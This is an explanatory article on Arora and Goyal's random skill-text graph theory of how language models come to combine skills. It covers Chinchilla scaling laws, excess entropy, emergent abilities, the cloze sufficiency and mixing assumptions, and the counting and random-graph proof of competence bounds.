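# The random skill-text graph theory of how language models come to combine skills

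## What problem is the skill-text graph meant to solve?

The random skill-text graph theory is a mathematical account of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come to use several skills at once. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind proposed it in 2023. They modeled written language as a network that links each passage to a few randomly chosen skills, which a reader needs to understand it. They used this model and measured regularities in how prediction improves as language models grow to derive lower bounds on a language model's competence at single skills and at combinations of skills.

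A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* gives the example "Fuel costs an arm and a", after which a good model assigns most of the probability to "leg". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights of its connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody explicitly teaches the model what irony is or how to divide two numbers, yet large models have some ability with both.

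### Entropy and excess entropy

The usual score for such predictions is the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text, measured here in nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

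No model can bring the loss to zero, because the preceding words do not settle what a writer will put next. Suppose that after some phrase "tea" and "coffee" each follow half the time. A perfect predictor gives each of them 0.5 and still pays 0.69 on average. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 pays 1.20. The first figure is the entropy of the choice, its built-in unpredictability, and the remaining 0.51 comes from the model's own misjudgement. The same split holds for language as a whole:

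cross-entropy loss = entropy of language + excess entropy

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and it is the only part of the loss that better training can remove. Arora and Goyal's argument is based entirely on this excess loss.

How fast the excess shrinks is an empirical matter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted one curve to their final losses. The resulting scaling law carries the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they built to test their conclusions:

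L = A + B/N^0.34 + C/D^0.28, with A = 1.69, B = 406.4 and C = 410.7

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the constant A as the entropy of natural text. The term in N is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the term in D is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The sum of these two terms is the excess entropy.

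A tenfold increase in N divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, about 2.2, and a tenfold increase in D divides the data penalty by 10^0.28, about 1.9. Increasing both tenfold therefore cuts the excess roughly in half. The values below are calculated from the formula, and the third row is Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Excess entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 0.99 | 2.68 |
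| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |

Between the last two rows, the total loss drops by only 6 per cent while the excess halves, so the total alone makes the improvement look very small. N and D each grow tenfold from one row to the next, and training compute grows roughly with their product, so each row takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one above it.

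The 2022 constants still appear in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the printed formula poorly fits 240 of the original data points, which they reconstructed from a published graph. Rounding the exponents caused part of the error, and the original fitting program had also stopped too early. Their own fit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in both N and D divides the excess by about 2.3, so Arora and Goyal's rule of thumb that the excess halves with each tenfold increase still holds. The size of the excess is less certain. For Chinchilla, the old constants give 0.25 and the new ones 0.16, mostly because the two fits give different values for the entropy of language, which nobody can observe directly.

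Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the Chinchilla form was fitted to small training runs and used to predict the losses of much larger ones, with a fiftyfold gap in compute between the two groups. The predictions became less accurate as the gap widened. Forecasting skills at scales several orders of magnitude larger relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

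### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

In the early 2020s researchers kept finding tasks on which language models did not improve as smoothly as their loss curves would suggest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters answered 1 per cent of problems correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8 per cent and one with 175 billion answered 80 per cent. If all three models saw 300 billion training tokens, the figure that Hoffmann and colleagues list for the largest GPT-3 model, the Chinchilla formula puts their losses at 2.13, 2.09 and 2.00. Someone who knew these losses and the first two accuracies would have had no reason to expect the third to be 80 per cent.

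Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They took the broader idea, that a change in quantity can cause a change in quality, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

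One of their cases, the Word in Context benchmark, shows how badly such forecasts can go. It tests whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM, a later model also trained to predict the next token, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

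Wei and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy of the correct answers on six emergent tasks. It improved even among small models whose accuracy was still close to random, so the models were getting better before their accuracy showed it. But this did not tell the researchers at what size accuracy would start to rise. Researchers still dispute how much the jumps in accuracy reflect changes in the models and how much they reflect the way the tasks are scored. Arora and Goyal asked how a small, steady fall in average loss could add up to competence that people recognise as a skill.

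### More combinations than a corpus can hold

A short comic poem that explains a point of physics requires a language model to combine several skills in a few lines. The number of such combinations quickly exceeds the number of texts in any collection. Quanta Magazine gives the example of 1,000 skills, which allow 1,000^4, or a trillion, sequences of four. If order does not matter and no skill repeats, there are about 41 billion sets of four and about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six.

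Whether a corpus could cover every combination of skills depends on how many skills are combined. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were cut into passages of 500 tokens, each needing ten skills (both numbers are only for illustration), there would be 2.8 billion passages. Each would contain 210 different sets of four skills and also 210 sets of six. With a thousand skills to choose from, the corpus would have room for every set of four about fourteen times over, but for fewer than one in two thousand of the sets of six. So if a model handles most combinations of six skills, most of those combinations cannot have appeared in its training data. Success with combinations of four would prove much less.

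Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability compositional generalisation, which means understanding or producing new combinations of familiar parts. In a classic example used in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought has this property throughout, and that the neural networks of the time lacked it and so could not serve as models of the mind.

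Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the charge experimentally. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice", and Lake and Baroni wanted to know whether a network could do the same. They built a miniature language of 20,910 navigation commands, such as "jump left" or "walk around right thrice", and trained recurrent networks, then the leading design for language, to translate each command into a sequence of actions.

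The results depended on the kind of novelty the networks faced. When Lake and Baroni picked the test commands at random from the whole set, the best network translated 99.8 per cent of them correctly, although none had appeared in training. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best average was 20.8 per cent. The networks also failed at the closest analogue of the "dax" case, in which a network saw one verb only by itself and then had to use it inside longer commands. Arora and Goyal's model draws its combinations at random, so it deals with the kind of novelty that even those early networks handled well.

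Current models do far better than the networks of 2017. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They still see a gap between these models and people, because a misspelling or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but they think the gap is smaller than it has ever been.

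The question is also contentious. A 2021 paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text they have seen without reference to meaning. It is hard to describe a model that way if it reliably handles combinations of skills missing from its training data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that Arora's work, especially the experiments that followed the theory, settled the matter against the parrot view. Bender declined to comment, citing a lack of time.

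### Why a random graph, and why scaling laws

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A graph is bipartite if its nodes fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. Arora and Goyal put skills in one group and pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, in the other. An edge joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. For example, the skill of detecting irony has an edge to every ironic text.

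A random graph is one whose edges are determined by chance. In the textbook version, which goes back to work by Paul Erdős, Alfréd Rényi and Edgar Gilbert in 1959, a separate flip of a biased coin determines whether each pair of nodes is connected. In the skill graph, each text piece is instead connected to a fixed number of randomly chosen skills. Writers choose their subjects with care, but treating the connections as random is useful because nobody has a list of the skills that language requires or a record of which passage needs which. Mathematicians can prove statements about nearly all random graphs of a given type without knowing any particular one.

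The properties of a random graph can also change suddenly. For example, when the coin's bias rises past a certain value, almost no nodes are left without edges. According to Quanta Magazine, this was part of what attracted Arora and Goyal, who were looking for a mathematical setting in which unexpected behaviour begins at a threshold.

Arora began by asking where the new abilities came from and whether next-word prediction alone could produce them. He and Goyal thought it would be difficult to explain this mathematically by following the training algorithm as it adjusts billions of parameters. Companies such as OpenAI also did not publish their training and test data, and the two wanted conclusions that would cover models nobody had built yet. A scaling law let them work without that data and include future models. They therefore took the fall in loss it predicts as given, without asking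 how training achieves it, and worked out what that fall implies for skills.

That choice makes the theory independent of any particular architecture but limits what it can explain. A single overall loss figure does not measure how quickly a model improves at mathematics compared with everyday prose, and it guarantees nothing about text unlike the training data. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed sharply in their emergent abilities once the type of text changed. Arora and Goyal therefore restrict their guarantees to text drawn from the same distribution as the corpus.

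As a model's excess entropy falls, it makes significant mistakes on a smaller share of text pieces. Because each text piece draws its skills at random, only a small share of skills can have a high concentration of those mistakes. The theory's central claim follows from this: each time the excess entropy halves, the guaranteed minimum competence extends to combinations of twice as many skills, even if most of those combinations never occurred in the training data.

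## How does the model represent text, skills and competence?

In Arora and Goyal's skill graph, a text piece needs a skill if a reader must use that skill to answer questions about the text. Every text piece needs the same number of skills, k. The set of skills may be very large, but it must be much smaller than the set of text pieces.

The graph below has six text pieces, four skills and k = 2. "Pronouns" stands for the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to.

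| Text piece | Skills it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | pronouns, causality |
| 2 | pronouns, irony |
| 3 | causality, arithmetic |
| 4 | pronouns, arithmetic |
| 5 | causality, irony |
| 6 | pronouns, causality |

Each text piece has two edges, so there are twelve in all. Pronouns and causality have four each, and arithmetic and irony have two each. The pairs were chosen at random, so two texts happen to need both pronouns and causality, and none needs both arithmetic and irony.

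A model's competence at a skill is, roughly, the share of that skill's text pieces that it gets right. Suppose one model fails on texts 3 and 4 and another fails on texts 1 and 6. Both have an error share θ of one third, but their competence differs:

| | Fails on 3 and 4 | Fails on 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Causality | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 |
| Irony | 1 | 1 |
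| Pronouns with causality | 1 | 0 |

How good a model is at arithmetic therefore depends on where its errors fall as well as on the error share. Arora and Goyal's main theorem limits how many skills can be as weak as arithmetic is in the first column.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The theory's example of a text that needs several skills is a sentence the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. Readers choose the councilmen because they know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councils want to prevent this. If the sentence ended with "advocated violence", they would choose the demonstrators.

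The hardest step is resolving the pronoun, but a reader must also understand that "because" introduces a cause, and must know something about councilmen, demonstrators and permits. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun might be about a kitchen or a football match and require different knowledge. Someone who collected texts that require pronoun resolution would find that they also require many other kinds of skills. Arora and Goyal use this variety to justify random edges.

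The theory counts knowledge about permits as a skill. But *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on Arora and Goyal's definitions, restricts the word to reusable procedures such as arithmetic or logical reasoning and excludes factual knowledge. The mathematics works with either usage because it never requires a list of skills.

To test whether a model has understood the sentence, one can add the cloze question "Who feared violence?" and offer two answers, the councilmen and the demonstrators. A human reader is certain of the answer, so the entropy of the human choice is zero. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of which is excess entropy. English has many ambiguous pronouns, so a model that never learned to resolve them would often have this kind of excess entropy.

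A misunderstanding can also show up in ordinary prediction, without any added question. Chen and Arora's (2024) lecture slides, *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, use the example of a sentence about a glass that falls from a table onto a marble floor. Humans continue with "shattered" seven times in eight and "bounced" once in eight. A model with these probabilities reversed has an excess entropy of 1.46 nats at that word, which the slides give in bits as more than 2.

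Chen and Arora reason that a large model cannot often make mistakes of this size, because its average excess is below 0.1. The two published fits for Chinchilla give higher averages, 0.16 and 0.25 nats. If Chinchilla predicted perfectly everywhere else, those averages would still allow a mistake like "bounced" at 11 to 17 per cent of positions. The argument becomes convincing only as the excess falls further. However, Chen and Arora note that Winograd's type of question, which researchers had long considered hard, became trivial after models grew about tenfold over a year or two.

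### How the corpus comes about

Arora and Goyal imagine that a random process writes the corpus. It first draws k skills independently from a probability distribution μ₁ over all skills, which need not be uniform. A procedure called GEN then turns the k skills into a text piece t and assigns it a weight μ₂(t), its probability of appearing in the corpus. Finally, a procedure called CLOZE adds multiple-choice questions that test a reader's understanding of the text. The result is a "degree-k skill cluster".

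GEN and CLOZE are unknown processes, and the proofs do not depend on how they work. GEN could turn the same skills into a legal notice or a joke. The weights only have to be consistent with the skill probabilities, so that texts needing a given skill turn up as often as the process draws that skill. Arora's 2023 talk on the theory, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, also describes the distribution of texts as arbitrary and unknown. *Skill-Mix* (2023), which tests models on combinations of skills, notes that the theory could in principle apply to data other than text because it assumes so little about what texts and skills are.

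A text piece may come with the passage that preceded it in a longer document. The model can use that passage as context, but its score covers only the text piece.

Since the draws are independent, the process can pick the same skill twice. With four equally likely skills and k = 2, this happens a quarter of the time. With 10,000 equally likely skills and k = 10, it happens in fewer than one text in 200, so Arora and Goyal treat the k skills as distinct.

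### Competence and the charging of errors

The theory defines competence at a skill s through a task in which s is fixed, the other k − 1 skills are drawn from μ₁, and GEN and CLOZE produce a text with questions. The model's error rate is its expected loss on such questions, and its competence is one minus the error rate. For a combination of m skills, all m are fixed and the remaining k − m are drawn. A text piece has only k skills, so m can be at most k.

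Under this definition, competence is a matter of degree. Even people who can resolve pronouns misread some. A model that resolves pronouns correctly in 84 per cent of the relevant texts has a competence of 0.84.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an error rate defined as expected loss could exceed one. In their proofs, Arora and Goyal instead count a model as failing on a text piece if its total loss on the cloze questions there is at least 1/2. With a single question, this happens when the model gives the right answer a probability of 61 per cent or less, so a probability of 50 per cent counts as a failure. The threshold is chosen for convenience, and Chen and Arora use two thirds. If the average loss per text piece is δ, the model can fail on at most a share 2δ of the text pieces, because more failures alone would push the average above δ. A limit on the average loss therefore also limits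 θ.

One text piece belongs to many tasks. Chen and Arora treat the councilmen sentence as a text with five skills, so it counts towards five tasks for single skills, ten for pairs, ten for triples, five for sets of four and one for all five, 31 in total. If the model gets the question wrong, the error counts against it in all 31. Its measured competence at causality therefore falls even if it handled the causal link and the politics correctly and got only the pronoun wrong.

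Arora and Goyal accept this unfairness for two reasons. It makes measured competence a lower bound on true competence, at least as far as errors go. It also means they do not have to define what a skill is or how a reader combines several skills, which nobody has managed to express mathematically.

But a correct answer also counts for every skill, so a model that picks "councilmen" just because the word often appears near "feared" gets credit for all five skills. The lower bound therefore holds only if a model cannot answer the cloze questions without understanding the text. *Skill Neologisms* identifies as a key assumption that closed-form questions can test the understanding of any text. This is easier to accept for a text that asks for the next number in a sequence than for a poem.

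### The Cloze Sufficiency Assumption

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token, but competence is measured with cloze questions, which ordinary text does not contain. Arora and Goyal connect the two with the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. Under this assumption, the model's average loss on cloze questions is within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess entropy in next-token prediction. With a factor of 1.1, Chinchilla's average cloze loss would be at most 0.18 or 0.28 nats, depending on which of the two fits is used, and the model would fail on at most 35 or 55 per cent of text pieces.

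A theorem about a special kind of question supports the assumption. The question is whether the next word at some point in the text belongs to list (a) or list (b). List (a) contains every word to which the human distribution gives a higher probability than the model does, and list (b) contains the rest. In the earlier example, where the model gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 although each follows half the time, list (a) contains only "coffee". Its probability is 0.5 under the human distribution and 0.1 under the model, a gap of 0.4. No other division of the words would produce a larger gap.

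Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this gap in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Averaged over the text, the gap for a model with excess entropy ε is at most

√(2ε)

The textbook form of the inequality gives half this value for the gap as defined here, but both forms contain the square root. The larger bound is 0.71 for an excess of 0.25 and guarantees nothing for an excess of 0.5 or more.

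The theorem is much weaker than the assumption that error is proportional to excess entropy. Under that assumption, halving the excess halves the error, but it divides the theorem's square-root bound by only 1.4. Halving the bound requires a fourfold fall in the excess. Since a tenfold increase in parameters and training tokens roughly halves the excess, this would take a hundredfold increase in both, and about ten thousand times the compute. The prediction that every tenfold scaling doubles the size of the combinations a model can handle depends on the assumption of proportionality. With the square-root bound alone, doubling would take two such steps.

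The square root comes from cases where humans are undecided. If they split evenly between two continuations, a model that gives 60 and 40 per cent is off by 0.1 and has an excess of 0.020 nats. At 70 and 30 per cent it is off by 0.2, and the excess rises to 0.087 nats, more than four times as much. When humans are certain, the excess grows roughly in proportion to the error. A model that gives the right answer 90 per cent has an excess of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 80 per cent has 0.22.

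Good comprehension questions, such as the one about the councilmen, have a definite answer, so it is reasonable to expect error on them to be roughly proportional to loss. It is less clear that this loss falls at the same rate as the excess entropy of the whole corpus. Much of that excess may come from slightly wrong probabilities for equally suitable words, and a model could improve those probabilities a great deal without understanding pronouns any better.

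### Evidence on loss and performance

Arora had come across the same square root three years earlier. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, studied text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. They treated it as sentence completion. After the words "This movie is", a favourable review makes "great" more likely than "boring". For a model with excess entropy ε, they proved that the classification loss is at most

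τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss that would remain even if the model's predictions were perfect, B limits the size of the classifier's weights, and γ measures the share of the training distribution that the task's texts make up. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, a model could make all its errors on them, and its excess loss on reviews would then be a thousand times its average. Saunshi and colleagues thought errors would probably be spread more evenly in practice.

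They also looked for the square root in an experiment, training a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on film and product reviews. At several points during training, they compared its prediction loss with its loss on sentiment classification. A square-root curve fitted the results reasonably well. This is only weak evidence against proportional tracking, because the model was small, they tested only one classification task, and the curve had three constants that they could adjust to fit the data.

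*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) tests how far prediction loss determines performance on other tasks by comparing models that predict text equally well. Further training raised accuracy on those tasks even after the loss had stopped improving. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and a training method designed to harm performance on the tasks did so without changing the loss. If cloze questions behave like those tasks, a single factor cannot convert loss into error for every model.

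*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) relates the training loss of models of several sizes to their performance on 12 tasks. It explains that the link between training loss and task performance needs evidence because the training loss is an average over all documents, and some documents have a much higher loss than others. If the corpus contains nothing like a task, the loss on that task also depends on other factors, such as model size.

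For translation, *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that cross-entropy kept falling as the training set grew, while translation quality scores sometimes got worse before improving, or improved before getting worse. This happened when the training data did not suit the task well. Arora and Goyal's guarantees cover only text from the training distribution, so this result limits where their theory applies more than it contradicts the theory. These studies show that close tracking is far from automatic, but they don't test the assumption directly, because none of them measured cloze loss against excess entropy.

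Excess entropy is an average per token, but the theory counts failures per text piece. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a whole sequence grows in proportion to its length. At 0.25 nats per token, a passage of 500 tokens accumulates 125 nats, far above the limit of 1/2 at which a text piece counts as failed. The Cloze Sufficiency Assumption compares the loss on questions with the average for a single token, so it is most plausible if each text piece has only one question or a few. If there were a question at every place where a model might go wrong, the model would fail on nearly every text piece.

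*The Coverage Principle* is about the related problem of whether a trained model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Limiting the loss per token does not guarantee this. But in one experiment, a model met this condition even though its divergence over whole sequences was large, so high loss can make a model look worse than it is.

### Do skills really mix at random?

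The theory assumes that a text piece needs k independently drawn skills. Chen and Arora's slides call this the Mixing Assumption, and *Skill-Mix* calls it the key assumption of the theory. It is false of language as a whole, because a text that needs knowledge of chemical bonds is likely to need knowledge of acids too, and unlikely to need the rules of cricket.

This matters because a model's errors can be confined to fewer texts when related skills cluster together. For example, a corpus might have 10,000 equally common skills, 100 of them from chemistry, with five skills in each text. If chemistry skills occur only in texts that need no other skills, those texts make up 1 per cent of the corpus, and a model could fail on just these and have no competence at any chemistry skill. If chemistry skills mix at random with all the others, they occur in 4.9 per cent of texts, and the model would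 have to fail on all of those to do equally badly. Random mixing therefore raises the loss of a model that is bad at chemistry.

Lists of skills taken from real data suggest that subjects matter. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) used GPT-4 to extract skills from 5,200 examples in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Many of the skill names refer to subjects, such as "practical-biology-and-ecology" and "economic_and_business_analysis". But a language model chose these labels, and they do not show how often two skills occur in the same text.

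Skills also depend on one another in ways that the graph leaves out. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates which skills many language models have mastered, counting a skill as mastered if the model is predicted to answer more than half of the relevant questions correctly. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but those 52 were less than a third of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules. This suggests that some skills come before others, whereas in Arora and Goyal's graph skills differ only in frequency. The finding does not contradict random mixing, which concerns the skills that texts need, not the skills that models have.

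*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) defines such an order by whether learning one skill reduces the training needed for another. The proportion of skills linked in this way depends heavily on how the data is divided into skills. The researchers found 97.4 per cent of the possible links when they treated types of instruction in Alpaca as skills, but only 3.9 per cent when they treated the sources of a legal corpus as skills.

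### Several clusters instead of one

Arora and Goyal account for differences in subject by dividing the corpus into skill clusters, such as mathematics, newspapers, science and coding. The clusters draw on the same set of skills, but each text piece belongs to only one cluster. Skills then have to mix randomly only within each cluster, and the proof applies to each cluster separately. The model can therefore allow for bonds and acids occurring together in a science cluster.

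As noted earlier, however, the overall loss is a weighted average of the losses in the clusters, so it does not determine progress in any one subject. Suppose everyday prose makes up 90 per cent of a corpus with an excess of 0.20, and mathematics makes up 10 per cent with an excess of 0.70. The overall excess is 0.25. If the excess for everyday prose falls to 0.06 and mathematics does not improve, the overall excess still falls by about half. Someone who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that the guarantee for mathematics had improved.

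Random mixing is more plausible within smaller clusters. Calculus and number theory need different skills, so one could put them in separate clusters and then divide each by topic. But the proof requires every cluster to have far more text pieces than skills, which limits how small the clusters can be. Arora and Goyal leave clusters within clusters to future work.

Some later models add structure of this kind. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses several classes of skills and texts, but the connections within each class are still random. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) criticise a different model in which every text has only one skill, which they say may be very unlike real text. In their own version, a model learns concepts from texts and then builds skills from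 those concepts, and it can acquire an advanced skill only after the simpler skills on which that skill depends. The number of concepts in a text varies around an average, but the links between texts and concepts are still random, so this version does not account for the tendency of related concepts to appear together.

Dividing the corpus by subject also weakens the guarantee for unusual combinations of skills. A comic poem that explains a point of physics needs skills that are common in different clusters, but each text piece can belong to only one. The combination would be rare both in a science cluster, which has little comic verse, and in a poetry cluster, which has little physics. The guarantee covers most combinations, weighted by how often the process draws them, so a model could fail at comic physics poems in both clusters and still satisfy it.

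## How does a low error rate become competence on most skills?

Suppose a model makes significant mistakes on 5 per cent of text pieces. If those texts were a random sample of the corpus, they would include about 5 per cent of the texts that need any given skill, so the model's competence at every skill would be about 0.95. But mistakes tend to have causes, such as a skill the model lacks. A model that never learned to resolve pronouns will fail on texts with ambiguous pronouns, so a few weak skills could account for most of its mistakes.

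The scaling law limits how many texts the model fails on, but not which ones. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, therefore let the failed texts be any set Y of the permitted size. Y may depend on the skill graph, because the model has trained on text from the same source and because the unknown procedures GEN and CLOZE may make some combinations of skills harder than others. The proof must hold even if an adversary sees the finished graph and then picks the failed texts to lower the model's performance on as many skills as possible.

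The main theorem limits how many skills can have low competence, even if an adversary chooses where the errors fall. It applies first to a uniform cluster, in which all skills are equally common and all text pieces have equal weight. For suitable values of α and β, in almost every random graph, all but a share α of the skills have errors on at most a share βθ of their text pieces, wherever the errors fall. With eight skills per text, θ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the smallest β that the theorem allows is about 3.3, so at least 80 per cent of skills have a competence of about 0.84 or more.

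### What counting alone proves

A much simpler argument gives a large part of this result. A cluster with T text pieces and S skills has kT edges, k from each text piece. If a share θ of the texts fail, they have kθT edges, which is a share θ of all edges. When texts far outnumber skills, every skill in a uniform cluster has nearly the same number of edges, kT/S. The share of failed texts per skill, averaged over all skills, must therefore equal θ, even if an adversary moves failures from one skill to another.

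In the earlier graph of six text pieces, one model failed on texts 3 and 4 and the other on texts 1 and 6. In both cases, four of the twelve edges lead to failed texts. The skills have different numbers of edges, but weighting each skill by its number of edges gives an average failure share of exactly one third for both models, the same as θ.

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average. If the average failure share is θ, it guarantees that fewer than a share α of the skills fail on more than θ/α of their texts. For θ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, at least 80 per cent of skills fail on no more than 25 per cent of their texts, so their competence is at least 0.75. Quanta Magazine explains the growth of single skills by the same kind of counting, in which fewer failed texts mean fewer edges between skills and failed texts. The argument does not need skills to mix at random,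 so it would hold even if chemistry skills occurred only with one another.

Arora and Goyal warn against a shortcut that looks similar. They print the equation

k × (average loss of a text piece) = average failure rate of a skill

and label it "Incorrect!", on the grounds that the model's errors may be correlated with the graph. The equation is indeed wrong, but correlation is not what makes it wrong. The mistake is the factor k. Count the loss as 1 for a failed text and 0 for any other. With k = 8 and failures on 20 per cent of texts, the equation would give an average failure rate of 1.6, which is impossible. Each failed text does count against k skills, but each skill also has k times as many texts as it would have if every text needed only one skill, and the two effects cancel. Without the k, the equation is simply the counting identity, which holds for every possible Y.

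Correlation between the errors and the graph affects how unevenly failures can fall across skills. If the errors were independent of the graph, every skill would fail on about a share θ of its texts. If they are correlated, counting alone allows the adversary to concentrate all the errors on a few skills, but the random graph argument limits how concentrated they can be.

### Counting the bad pairs

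The proof uses a standard technique from random graph theory. It shows that the expected number of counterexamples in a random graph is far below one, so almost every graph has none.

A counterexample would be a graph in which more than a share α of the skills each have more than a share βθ of their edges going to Y. Take αS of these skills and call the group Z. Each has about kT/S edges, so more than αβ × kθT edges join Y and Z. Since kθT edges leave Y in total, more than a share αβ of them end in Z. Call a pair of sets (Y, Z) bad if at least a share q = αβ of the edges from Y end in Z. A graph with no bad pair satisfies the theorem.

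Now fix Y and Z before drawing the graph. Each of the kθT edges from Y ends in Z with probability α, independently of the others, so on average a share α of them does. A bad pair needs the larger share q. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and multiplying it by the number of ways to choose Z and Y bounds the expected number of bad pairs. With C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things out of n, the bound is

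C(S, αS) × C(T, θT) × C(kθT, qkθT) × α^(qkθT) × (1 − α)^((1−q)kθT)

Strictly, this covers only a share of exactly q, but larger shares are even less likely, and including them adds a factor too small to affect the result.

Stirling's formula for factorials gives a good approximation of C(n, xn) for large n, namely 2^(H(x)n). Here H(x) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability x:

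H(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂(1/(1 − x))

After this substitution, the base-2 logarithm of the bound becomes

H(α)S + H(θ)T − kθT × D(q‖α)

The last factor is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin with probability q and a coin with probability α:

D(q‖α) = q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α))

The first term comes from the choice of Z, and it is negligible because texts far outnumber skills. With 10,000 skills, 2.8 billion text pieces, α = 0.2 and θ = 0.05, it is about 7,200, while the second term is about 800 million. The sign of the whole expression therefore depends on the other two terms. It is negative if

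k × D(αβ‖α) > H(θ)/θ

Arora and Goyal write this condition in a longer form, with several logarithms that combine into the relative entropy. When the condition holds, the expected number of bad pairs shrinks exponentially as the number of texts grows. The probability that a graph contains any bad pair is at most that expected number, so almost every graph contains none.

Both sides of the inequality are in bits per failed text. The right-hand side measures the adversary's freedom in choosing which texts fail. The left-hand side measures how unlikely it is that so many of a text's k random edges end in the chosen group of skills. At θ = 0.05 the adversary has 5.7 bits of choice for each failed text, or 0.72 bits per edge when k is 8. For α = 0.2, this lets the adversary direct at most 66 per cent of the edges from failed texts to the weakest fifth of the skills.

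The proof fixes Y first, because for a fixed Y the edges are independent and the probability is easy to calculate. It then adds up the probabilities for every Y the adversary might choose, so it also covers a Y chosen after looking at the graph.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Under the theorem, all but a share α of skills have a failure share of at most βθ, or qθ/α. Markov's inequality corresponds to q = 1, where every edge from a failed text ends in the weak group. The random graph therefore improves on Markov's bound to the extent that q is below one.

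The table gives the largest failure share for the stronger 80 per cent of skills in a uniform cluster with k = 8. Arora and Goyal plot curves for these three values of θ but do not compare those curves with simple counting. The last column is calculated here from the binomial distribution, and the other numbers from the formulas above.

| Error share θ | Counting alone | Theorem | Actual worst case |
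|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.13 |

In the first row, counting guarantees nothing, while the theorem guarantees a competence of 0.44.

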